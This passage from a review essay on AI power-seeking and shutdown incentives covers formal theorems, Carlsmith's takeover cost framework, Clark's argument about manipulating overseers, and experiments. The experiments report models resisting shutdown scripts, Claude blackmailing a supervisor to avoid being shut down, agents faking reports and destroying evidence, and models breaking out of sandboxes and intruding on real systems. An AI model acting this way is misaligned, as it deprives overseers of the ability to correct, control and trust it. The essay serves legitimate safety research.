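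| Thornley | The agent prefers a pressed button or an unpressed one | The agent can change the chance of a press, at a price its patience allows |

Changing either kind of assumption can reverse the result in the shutdown example, where an undiscounted agent continues for 3/4 of goals. Suppose training makes each goal for which Off is best nine times as likely as each other goal. The chance of continuing falls to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. Suppose instead that all goals are equally likely, with uniform rewards, but an attempt to continue succeeds only with probability q. If it fails, people erase the agent, an outcome worth 0 to it. The attempt is then better than Off for q × 3/4 of goals, which is less than half whenever q is less than 2/3.

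Maximizers, satisficers and random choosers all average 3/4, which is good evidence that rationality hardly affects the average. But these models all give every goal the same weight, so their agreement doesn't support that assumption. Similarly, a hundred predator-prey models that leave out fighting between predators might all predict more prey after a poisoning, but an ecologist couldn't learn from them whether the predators in a particular lake fight.

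### Goals compatible with training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) replaces arbitrary goals with goals that an agent could have learned. In training, the agent learns a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function that makes the trained agent's action optimal in every state it visited during training.

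Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts the agent down, and the others lead to more unvisited states. Some of these are *recurrent*, meaning that some policy can return to them again and again with certainty. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once.

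The proof adapts the reward swap used for optimal agents. Swapping rewards among new states doesn't affect what the agent did in training, so the resulting goal is still training-compatible. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of a recurrent state the agent could visit more than once on average, after discounting. Otherwise, the agent would do better by staying on to collect the recurrent state's reward repeatedly. Swapping the two rewards gives the recurrent state the higher one, so staying on becomes better.

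If n recurrent states qualify, there are n such swaps, each putting the high reward in a different place. Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem then implies that at least n goals favour staying on for every one that favours shutting down. So of the goals that favour one or the other, at least n/(n + 1) favour staying on, which is 75% when n = 3 and 99% when n = 99.

The agent must be more patient when the recurrent states are farther away. Suppose the agent first reaches a state at step k and can stay there forever. If it stays, the discounted number of visits to that state is γ^(k−1) + γ^k + … = γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ^(k−1) > 1 − γ.

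| Step at which the agent first reaches the state | Discount factor must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | About 0.724 |
| 10 | About 0.824 |
| 100 | About 0.966 |

In the shutdown example, the agent reaches A, B or C at step 2, so all three qualify once γ exceeds 0.5. If it instead reached them at steps 2, 5 and 10, two states would qualify at γ = 0.8, for a guarantee of 2/3, and all three would qualify at γ = 0.9, for a guarantee of 3/4.

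These thresholds are low compared with the near-total patience that Turner and colleagues needed, mainly because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. In an unpublished calculation with γ = 0.9 and independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, about 72.5% of goals favour continuing if the agent receives the reward for Off at every step, but more than 99.9% do if it receives that reward once. If the rewards instead lie between −1 and 0, about 95% of goals favour shutting down, because it ends a series of losses.

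Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. The right-hand column gives the effect of dropping each one.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | A system that has only learned habits may have no reward function whose values can be swapped |
| The goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set | The share n/(n + 1) is no longer a probability |
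| States and actions are finite in number | The proof can't simply count rearrangements |
| Rewards are never negative | Staying on can mean collecting more losses |
| The discount factor is high | Few or no recurrent states qualify |
| The agent can't get back to any training state from the new one | Training restricts some of the swaps. If A had appeared in training, the proof could rely only on B and C, for a guarantee of 2/3 |

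The theorem still treats goals symmetrically, but only in new states, where training leaves the rewards completely free. Krakovna and Kramar first describe a goal as a set of features that the agent favours or disfavours, but for simplicity they then let every state have its own reward. Features carry over from old situations to new ones. For example, the CoinRun agent ran to the end of an unfamiliar level, as it had learned to do. For an agent like this, swapping the rewards of shutdown and some other state might produce a goal that no combination of its learned features could express.

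Part of the result holds without assuming that goals are drawn at random. For every training-compatible goal that would lead an agent to accept shutdown in the new situation, at least n other training-compatible goals would not. A perfect training record therefore can't guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, and any guarantee would require knowing how training generalizes.

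### Whether counting goals predicts what training produces

The assumption of a random draw applies the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this principle in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticise the counting argument about scheming, but their objection applies equally to a random draw from the training-compatible set.

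They support it with the four-digit addition experiment mentioned earlier. There are 100 million pairs of numbers to add and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on only 992 problems. A function chosen at random from all those that fit these problems would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a new problem right, but the trained network learned to solve new problems.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent the bad functions. They deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data. In one test where guessing would be right half the time, these networks got less than 53% of new cases right, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. Ordinary training avoided the bad solutions even though they were numerous and close to the path it took.

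Belrose and Pope also object that the principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", we can give any event a 50% chance. Thorstad uses Dreamland, his network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, to exploit the same weakness. Dreamland also affects the theorem about trained agents, because if shutdown led to nine new sleeping states instead of one final state, the same kind of count would make most training-compatible goals favour sleep.

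A defender can answer that the outside world differs from Dreamland in the things goals are usually about. An agent that wants paperclips, money or cured patients could end up with very different amounts of them outside, but with none in any dream. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it relies on a view about which goals are likely, so the defender can no longer claim that the result holds whatever the agent wants.

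Two replies to the overfitting comparison are stronger than a general defence of indifference. First, overfitting was a real problem in machine learning, and researchers worked to find methods that avoid it. Their success doesn't show that people were wrong to expect the problem, or that training will avoid scheming without similar work. Second, CoinRun shows that a network can learn a simple pattern that holds beyond its training data but is the wrong one. Tests on more levels with the coin at the end would never have revealed the difference between that pattern and the intended one.

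*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives a more cautious version of the argument. If harmful goals greatly outnumber safe ones, we should expect a harmful one unless we have strong reason to think training selects for safe ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise prefers a "hazy" version, in which the many ways to become a schemer are only a reason to give that possibility substantial weight. Belrose and Pope reply that these "ways" are ill-defined, and that an equally hazy argument would have predicted overfitting. But evidence that training selects strongly doesn't show which goal it selects when two fit equally well. CoinRun suggests that the serious candidates are a few simple goals, and counting the rest doesn't help us choose among those few.

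A further dispute is whether an AI has a separate goal to count. Swapping rewards is a natural way to model an AI in which one component stores a goal and another pursues whatever is stored there. Belrose and Pope think end-to-end training rarely produces this division, because staying ready to pursue any goal takes capacity that the system could use for its actual task. In their example, a hospital's system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more plans might yield one in which staff clean the room forever and never operate, but they don't expect it to yield a plan to blackmail the hospital. The example is persuasive about that design, in which the classifier learned only from ordinary medical plans, but it is weaker evidence about an agent trained to achieve outcomes in the world by whatever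 plan works.

Thorstad makes the related complaint that rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". As in his example of the old lady, they matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Turner and colleagues' model includes neither training nor the learning of values, so we can't use it to find out whether an agent could. Krakovna and Kramar's model includes training, but only to remove goals, and nothing in the model makes one remaining goal easier to learn than another.

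### Random desires and the value of leaving less to chance

Even if goals are random, the prediction depends on what kind of randomness we assume. Gallow assigns probabilities to the possible desires of an ideally rational agent he calls Sia. He assumes that how much she likes each possible world is independent of how much she likes the others, that every world has the same average value for her, and that values above and below that average are equally likely. Under these assumptions, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if one has a certain outcome and the other is a gamble.

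This is compatible with the 3/4 in the shutdown example. Off is equally likely to be better or worse than each of A, B and C, but continuing is still the better choice 3/4 of the time because it can lead to any of the three. If 99 final states lay beyond the junction, Off would be better than any particular one of them half the time, but better than all of them only 1% of the time. The best reply to Gallow is therefore that comparing complete plans in pairs can hide a strong tendency to favour one first step. His own finding of a bias towards choices that allow more choices later partly reflects this tendency.

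When Sia has more than two options, she is also biased towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose she can have one certain outcome or either of two gambles, each spread evenly over four other outcomes, and her desires follow a normal distribution. The certain outcome is best about 40% of the time, and each gamble about 30%. A gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, so it is less often extremely high.

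Acquiring power often opens more options but leaves more to chance, so these biases can favor opposite choices. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision. He suggested that critics object to his way of spreading probability over desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead.

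### When power can't be ranked

Tarsney represents a position by the set of *lotteries* it makes available, where a lottery lists the probability of each final outcome. His agent maximizes expected utility. Its utility function is random, and Tarsney allows any distribution that meets three conditions: swapping the utilities of outcomes doesn't change how likely the function is, no region of possible functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. Each of his first four propositions is about a different sense in which one position can offer more power than another.

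| Proposition | The more powerful position offers | Chance that a random agent prefers it in a choice of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every lottery the other offers, and more | Above 50%, but not certain |
| 2 | A set of lotteries that extends beyond the other's in every direction | 100% |
| 3 | The other's lotteries with some outcomes swapped, and more | At least 50% |
| 4 | A set that extends in every direction beyond the other's after such a swap | Above 50%, but not certain |

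Proposition 1 can apply to survival, because an agent that no longer exists can't act, and a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. The shutdown example doesn't quite fit, since an agent that continues can no longer reach Off. If we also let it go from the junction to Off, an undiscounted agent strictly prefers continuing for 3/4 of goals and is indifferent for the rest. With ties broken at random, it continues 87.5% of the time.

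Gallow warned that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, because an ability with no downside can never make an agent worse off. Tarsney answers that his results also apply to choices where power has a downside. Under Proposition 2, almost every random agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

Proposition 5 states that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts which one a random agent will prefer. For example, suppose there are three final outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the other position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the other two.

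| Utilities of the three outcomes | Rule one out | Raise one to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that likes two of the three outcomes wants protection from the third, while an agent that likes only one wants to make that one more probable. Nearly all random agents choose the first position if nearly all are of the first kind, and the other position if nearly all are of the second kind. Both distributions of goals can meet Tarsney's conditions, so we can't say which position offers more power without knowing something about the agents' goals.

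A little knowledge restores the prediction. If we rescale the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0, the agent prefers to rule out one outcome whenever the middle outcome is worth more than 1/3. If the utilities are independent and uniform, this happens with probability 2/3.

Near-absolute power can restore the prediction too. Suppose a third position lets the agent give any outcome a probability of 98%, with 1% for each of the others. Every agent that cares which outcome occurs would prefer this to raising an outcome to 60%. It would also prefer this to ruling one out, unless it values the middle outcome at more than about 0.98 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If utilities are uniformly distributed, 98% of agents would choose the third position. It comes close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which is at least as good as any other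 position for every expected utility maximizer.

Tarsney adds that power in his sense doesn't have to come at other people's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any topping another suggests, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. His result about near-absolute power also assumes that such a position is available, and doesn't address what the agent would have to do and risk to reach it.

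### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- *Goal Realization*: some means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

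Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, so the first claim is true of money. He also works for a salary, which fits the second claim. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Very few people try to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most would find the prospect unappealing. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack such competing values or hold them too weakly to restrain them.

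He also argues that a theorem about shutdown supports a different step of the argument. Shutdown avoidance helps explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that already wants to disempower humanity, but not why it would want to do so.

Thorstad doubts that errors in training will produce the required indifference to people. Almost any system will be misaligned in some trivial way, such as caring slightly too much about green tea. He asked GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The refusal shows that a language model can recognize the unstated limits on an instruction, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do if it could act on the instruction and breaking those limits would help it succeed.

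A defender of the classic argument could also reply that the version Thorstad examines needs only *some* misaligned systems to seek power over humans, which is weaker than claiming that a wide range of agents would. The defender could add that the competing values might make no difference if gaining power were easy enough, just as a person who would never rob a bank might still pick up a banknote in an empty street.

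### Costs, chances of success and alternatives

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, examines how much of the classic argument depends on power being this easy to get. He focuses on attempts to take over the world, but intends the framework to also cover milder behaviour, such as interfering with shutdown.

An AI can rationally attempt a takeover only if it can make plans and those plans drive its behaviour. It must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and it must care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. It must also consider takeover when it searches for plans. Carlsmith notes that a person sent for coffee usually doesn't consider world domination, and would reject it immediately if they did.

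Given all this, the decision depends on five factors. They are how much the AI values its best alternative to takeover, how much it values the result of success, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes failure. In a simplified version, an attempt is worthwhile when

q × (S − I) + (1 − q) × F > B.

Here q is the chance of success, S the value of succeeding, I the strength of the objections, F the value of failing and B the value of the best alternative. The table sets S at 1 and gives the chance of success the agent would need. The numbers are illustrative.

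| Best alternative (B) | Objections (I) | Value of failure (F) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Above 10% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Above 50% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Above 90% |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Above 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Above 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

In every row of the table, the agent would benefit from having power if it could get it without giving anything up. Most of the theorems go no further than this, and whether the agent acts to gain power depends on the factors in the remaining columns.

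Carlsmith thinks the classic argument usually assumes that some AI could take over very easily, by many methods and with almost no risk of failure. Even a slight benefit is then reason enough to take over, and the AI can choose a method it doesn't object to. His example is Bostrom's AI with the goal of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to check that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure, and control of the world would make it 99.99% sure. Takeover is worth it if it takes no effort and is certain to succeed. But if there is a 1% chance that people will stop the AI and destroy the paperclip, trying leaves only about a 99% chance that the paperclip exists, so the AI does better to leave the world alone.

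An AI's objections to acts such as lying are also harder to avoid when it has few routes to power. With many routes, it might find one that requires no lies. If every feasible route involves lying or breaking into computers, fairly crude training against those acts might be enough to stop it. Carlsmith also repeats Ben Garfinkel's remark that although most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, this is no reason to think that a car from a factory won't work. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI's motives as reliably as a factory assembles a car.

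Much of the discussion under the essay was about the value of the best alternative. One commenter argued that an AI that wants paperclips could sell its services and buy a huge number of them, whereas a violent takeover would mean fighting people and other AIs, and might not gain enough over lawful trade to justify it. Another thought an AI with alien values would get almost nothing from cooperating, so B would be close to 0 and even a small chance of a successful takeover would be worth taking. A third pointed out that takeover need not be violent or illegal, since AIs might persuade people to hand over control.

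The framework also separates the two conclusions about AI risk, since the same agent could rationally disable its off switch and never try to gain control over humanity. Disabling the switch takes fewer steps and is more likely to succeed, so smaller benefits could justify it. A failed bid for control would also probably end in shutdown or retraining. This difference would disappear for an AI so capable that both were easy, and the classic argument is strongest for such an AI. Carlsmith thinks the incentives of weaker systems matter too, because people may depend on them to help make later ones safe.

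### An incentive without a distribution over goals

Clark tries to avoid the dispute about random goals. *The Veto Variable* starts from people's power to stop or change an AI, which Clark calls their veto. The argument covers any goal that takes time to achieve, requires the AI to keep running with the same objective, and isn't defined as requiring human welfare. If people might intervene, the AI expects to achieve less of its goal.

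Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units if nobody intervenes. There is a 5% chance of an intervention, which would make it lose 40 units on average. The expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2, which leaves 98. If the chance of intervention fell to 2% and nothing else changed, the AI would expect 99.2. Any single agent of the right kind would gain from a lower chance of intervention, so the argument needs no assumption about how common its goal is. Clark offers this as an answer to Gallow's worry about the choice of distribution.

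The derivation is valid but assumes much of what the counting theorems are meant to show. In the shutdown example, a quarter of goals rank Off highest, and an agent with one of those goals loses nothing if an intervention shuts it down. Clark's conditions exclude these goals from the start. The derivation shows that agents threatened by intervention would be better off with less of it, but not how many agents are threatened. Clark concedes that the central claim, with its conditions attached, is "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition.

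The argument's most demanding condition is that the agent must be *settled*. A settled agent sees no value in human intervention as a way to correct its goal or its mistakes in pursuing that goal. Suppose instead that half of all interventions would leave the agent 40 units worse off, and the other half would leave it 60 units better off by preventing errors. The average intervention would then benefit the agent by 10 units, so it should want more oversight. The argument also assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to the agents that Thornley proposes.

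A positive incentive can also be too small to matter. Clark points out that hardware failure and competing agents threaten an AI's goal in the same way as human intervention, and compares the AI's possible responses to oversight by their expected gain. In the example above, suppose a campaign to influence the overseers uses up 0.2 units and has a 50% chance of cutting the risk of intervention from 5% to 2%. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 units. The campaign also has a 10% chance of provoking an intervention that leaves the agent with 40 units instead of 98, an expected loss of 5.8. Including the 0.2 units used, complying is better by 5.4 units. Removing humanity would also remove the electricity, hardware and maintenance that people supply.

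In a second argument, the AI's goal is human welfare. It has no reason to eliminate humanity, but it might still gain by manipulating the few people who can overrule it. Clark supposes that 20,000 people out of 8.1 billion hold this power. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare and counts manipulation as a harm only to those manipulated, the harm is at most about 2.5 millionths of the total. A larger expected gain from avoiding interference would outweigh it. The calculation fails if the goal also counts everyone else's loss of control over the AI, or forbids manipulation. It also requires a settled agent, since an AI that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would lose something by manipulating them.

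Clark revised the paper over forty-five rounds of criticism by panels of AI models, and notes that their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent human experts. Clark also tested whether AI models could derive the incentive themselves. He gave eight models from different developers the premises, including that the agent does not count correction as a benefit of intervention, and asked what follows. Of the 79 answers, 60 stated that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. Six of the eight models gave the complete argument in most of their answers. A model can evidently draw this conclusion when given the premises, but the test didn't examine whether any model regards its own overseers this way.

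## Experiments on shutdown resistance and power-seeking

Clark's test showed that AI models can work out why an agent would want to avoid intervention. Other researchers have given AI systems a chance to act on such reasoning. Most of these systems are *large language models*, neural networks that first learn to predict text and then get further training to follow instructions and complete tasks. None of them is an idealized agent, so if they resist shutdown, the behaviour doesn't require fixed goals, unlimited planning or perfect coherence. But we can't tell from how often a model resists whether it does so for the reason given in the theorems, because at least four explanations could fit.

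| Explanation | How it would produce resistance | Change that should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | The model has a goal, sees that shutdown would prevent it, and acts to stay on | Let the model reach its goal even if it shuts down |
| Imitation of text | Stories about machines that fight for survival are common, and the model continues the pattern | Remove the details that resemble a story, but keep the incentive |
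| Confusion about instructions | Two instructions conflict, and the model misjudges which one matters more to its user | State which instruction takes priority |
| Habits from training | Training rewarded getting past obstacles, and the model does so here too | Retrain the model with different rewards, but keep the test the same |

The explanations can also combine. For example, a model might misjudge what its user wants and then reason correctly about how to achieve it. Models also often suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this suspicion changes the behaviour of its model Claude Mythos 5.2.

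### Palisade's shutdown tests

The research group Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials of shutdown resistance on 13 models, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper about halting AI agents. In the procedure Thorstad describes, a model solves a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warns that the next use of the command will start a script that shuts the model down. Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

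OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the message added that it should shut down even if this interfered with its current task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

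*The Law of Stop* reports a higher maximum, 97% for some models, even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and whether it appeared in the user's message or in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

An idealized agent whose only goal was to answer maths problems would have resisted under all these wordings, because accepting shutdown doesn't help it answer more problems. GPT-5 and o3 therefore weren't pursuing that goal alone. Confusion explains their results well, because they resisted when they had no instructions about shutdown and almost never did when they had them. It explains Grok 4's results less well, since an instruction to shut down even at the expense of the task is hard to misunderstand. Grok 4 may have had a stronger habit of finishing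 tasks, or it may have understood the instruction and given it less weight than the maths. The resistance rates alone don't show which of these explanations is right.

### Resistance under clearer instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tested the confusion explanation. They rebuilt Palisade's environment and studied mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to hand in all its answers at the end. The third time it asked for a problem, a message warned that the next request would shut it down, so a model that complied with the shutdown couldn't hand in its work.

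| Version of the test | Models | Share that complied at once |
|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% |
| User says in advance to allow shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% |
| User gives shutdown priority and explains how to comply | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace the wiped one | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | 100% |
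| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | 100% |

Each figure for Gemini comes from 1,000 episodes, and those for the two OpenAI models come from 500. If a model never resists in 1,000 independent episodes, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Google DeepMind accepts that more samples might reveal some resistance, and that resistance could return in a modified environment.

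The researchers counted an episode as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged its shutdown in the other 93% of episodes. In many of those, it handed in answers early or saved work, which Palisade wouldn't have counted as resistance. More seriously, Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's permission to run, even after the user had told it to allow shutdown. In other episodes it did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown, which is why the clearer instructions also explained what to do.

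Gemini's written reasoning supports the confusion explanation. Without an advance instruction to allow shutdown, the reasoning expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant episodes. With the instruction, there were far fewer non-compliant episodes, but the share rose to 89%, or about 140 of the 160 episodes in which Gemini didn't comply at once.

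But the reasoning also contains the step from ends to means that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the user had told it to allow shutdown, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its main task, or at least to save its progress. The model was unsure what its user wanted, settled on the maths, and treated shutdown as an obstacle. So confusion explains which goal it pursued, and instrumental reasoning explains what it did next. (A model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that caused its action.)

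In the version with a late shutdown, all three models complied once they had handed in their work, which is strong evidence against a general drive to survive. But this result can't distinguish confusion over conflicting instructions from instrumental reasoning, because finishing the task first removes both the conflict and the need to stay on to complete the task.

Compliance had already reached 100% without the warning about replacement, so adding it couldn't show whether giving the model a reason for the shutdown request reduces resistance. Thorstad nonetheless treats the warning as such a reason, and the result as further evidence that clear requests work. The result does show that a graver threat doesn't bring resistance back once the priorities are clear. Researchers could test for a mild preference for survival, which Google DeepMind doesn't rule out, by adding the same warning to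 the original, unclear instructions.

A commenter thought the post had missed the point, arguing that the models recognized that avoiding shutdown would help with their task but gave priority to explicit instructions. Developers can prevent one such behaviour by adding a sentence to the prompt, but they can't list every unwanted way of completing a task in advance, and training on longer tasks may strengthen the reasoning that leads to these behaviours.

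One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. A model shows the narrow kind when it avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task, and the general kind when training has made it seek its own preservation whenever it has the choice. The researcher thought the narrow kind, together with instruction-following, was enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that the narrow kind was the concern, since a model that reasons this way about maths problems could do the same about larger projects.

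Their disagreement is mostly about future systems, because both accept that the models put instructions first in this test. A further experiment could keep the priority of shutdown perfectly clear while making the unfinished task more important. If resistance returned, confusion couldn't explain it. Another experiment could save and submit the answers automatically. A model that weighs consequences would then have no reason to resist, but one with a habit of getting past obstacles might still do so.

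### Blackmail in a simulated company

Thorstad describes an experiment from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. The company's model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. In a deliberately extreme variant, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved his life.

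Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation here than in the maths test, because ordinary office instructions are hard to mistake for a request to blackmail someone. Instrumental reasoning fits well, since the threat is a means of preventing the shutdown. But imitation also fits, because the scenario resembles a thriller, with a deadline and an executive hiding an affair. A model that has learned to continue text might produce blackmail because that is what usually comes next in such stories.

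To separate these explanations, researchers can keep the affair and remove the threat of shutdown, or keep both but make it impossible for the executive to cancel the shutdown. A model that uses blackmail to avoid shutdown should stop in both cases, while one that continues a familiar plot may not. Researchers can also present the same incentives as a dull technical problem, which removes the plot but keeps the reason to act. The first kind of model should still act on those incentives, while the second may not.

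High blackmail rates in such a test also depend on how its designers set the factors in Carlsmith's framework. Here the model's best alternative to blackmail is shutdown, and the emails give it an obvious method with a good chance of success. The study therefore shows that many models lack an objection to blackmail strong enough to stop them in these circumstances. It can't show how often such circumstances arise in ordinary work.

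*The Law of Stop* also describes a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios in which models face threats to their survival and sometimes choose unethical ways to preserve themselves. In a related case study, AI agents managing finances faked profit reports when faced with dismissal, overwrote the raw data to destroy the evidence, and denied it when confronted. A dishonest employee might do the same, so this case also raises the question of imitation. The answer may not matter much to a victim, since overwritten records are lost whether the agent was reasoning about survival or copying a fraudster.

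### Agents that go beyond their permitted access

Besides resisting shutdown, an agent may seek power by using access it doesn't have permission to use, such as someone else's password. Developers often run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in intentionally weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones.

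Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding software flaws but broke out of its sandbox less often. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognize useful means to their goals, but this result suggests that ability alone doesn't determine how often a model uses them. Training may also affect whether a model takes an opportunity it recognizes.

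Confusion about the rules may explain some of the remaining cases. O’Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. These measures include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking its actions before they run, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. Comparing the description alone with the other measures would show how much of the behaviour comes from not knowing the limits.

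In 2026 some Claude models also gained unauthorized access to third parties' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe. A model that believed what it had been told would have thought its targets were simulated, so these cases provide little evidence about whether it would knowingly break into a real system.

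That excuse is harder to apply to a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. In this test and the four earlier cases, evaluators had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

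Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. It also faults the models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness resembles instrumental reasoning, but only over the short term. A model that breaks into a server to finish an exercise uses access as a means to an end, much as Omohundro's chess robot uses computing power. The robot's goal makes computing power useful in every future game, but the exercise gives the model no reason to keep its access afterwards.

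All these incidents happened in testing. For monitored use of the later model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and judges that the model took them to finish the user's task rather than to pursue an independent goal. It found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. Monitoring can miss things, but in both testing and monitored use, the models overstepped limits to complete a task and showed no sign of a longer-term effort to gain power.

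### From resistance in tests to catastrophe

Thorstad examines how far such experiments support the larger argument about AI risk. The argument starts with the observation that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. The next step is that some future systems will probably do so too unless developers intervene substantially, and the last is that some will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad expects little dispute about the first two steps but thinks the last needs much more evidence.

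He gives four reasons for caution about Palisade's results. The task involved no serious harm, it was a single task in a single study, most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4, and Google DeepMind's wording removed resistance in the three models it tested. The point about Grok 4 is fair for models told to allow shutdown. But without that instruction, the three most capable models each resisted at least 88% of the time, so an operator who forgot it would have had trouble shutting down any of them.

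The absence of serious harm matters because a model that ignores a shutdown script to finish some sums might still stop if lives were at stake. In Anthropic's study, however, most models were willing to cancel the emergency alert, which would have let a person die. This weakens the hope that high stakes will restrain them, although the person was fictional and the scenario deliberately extreme. None of the experiments tested an agent that could really have caused a catastrophe.

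### Resistance learned from reward

Reinforcement learning can produce shutdown resistance even in agents that don't process language. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) describes a 2017 experiment by Jan Leike and colleagues in a gridworld designed to test whether agents allow interruption. An agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C, which directly adjusts the probability of each action, learned to resist. The environment was the same and neither agent processed language, so the difference came from the training method rather than from imitation or misread instructions.

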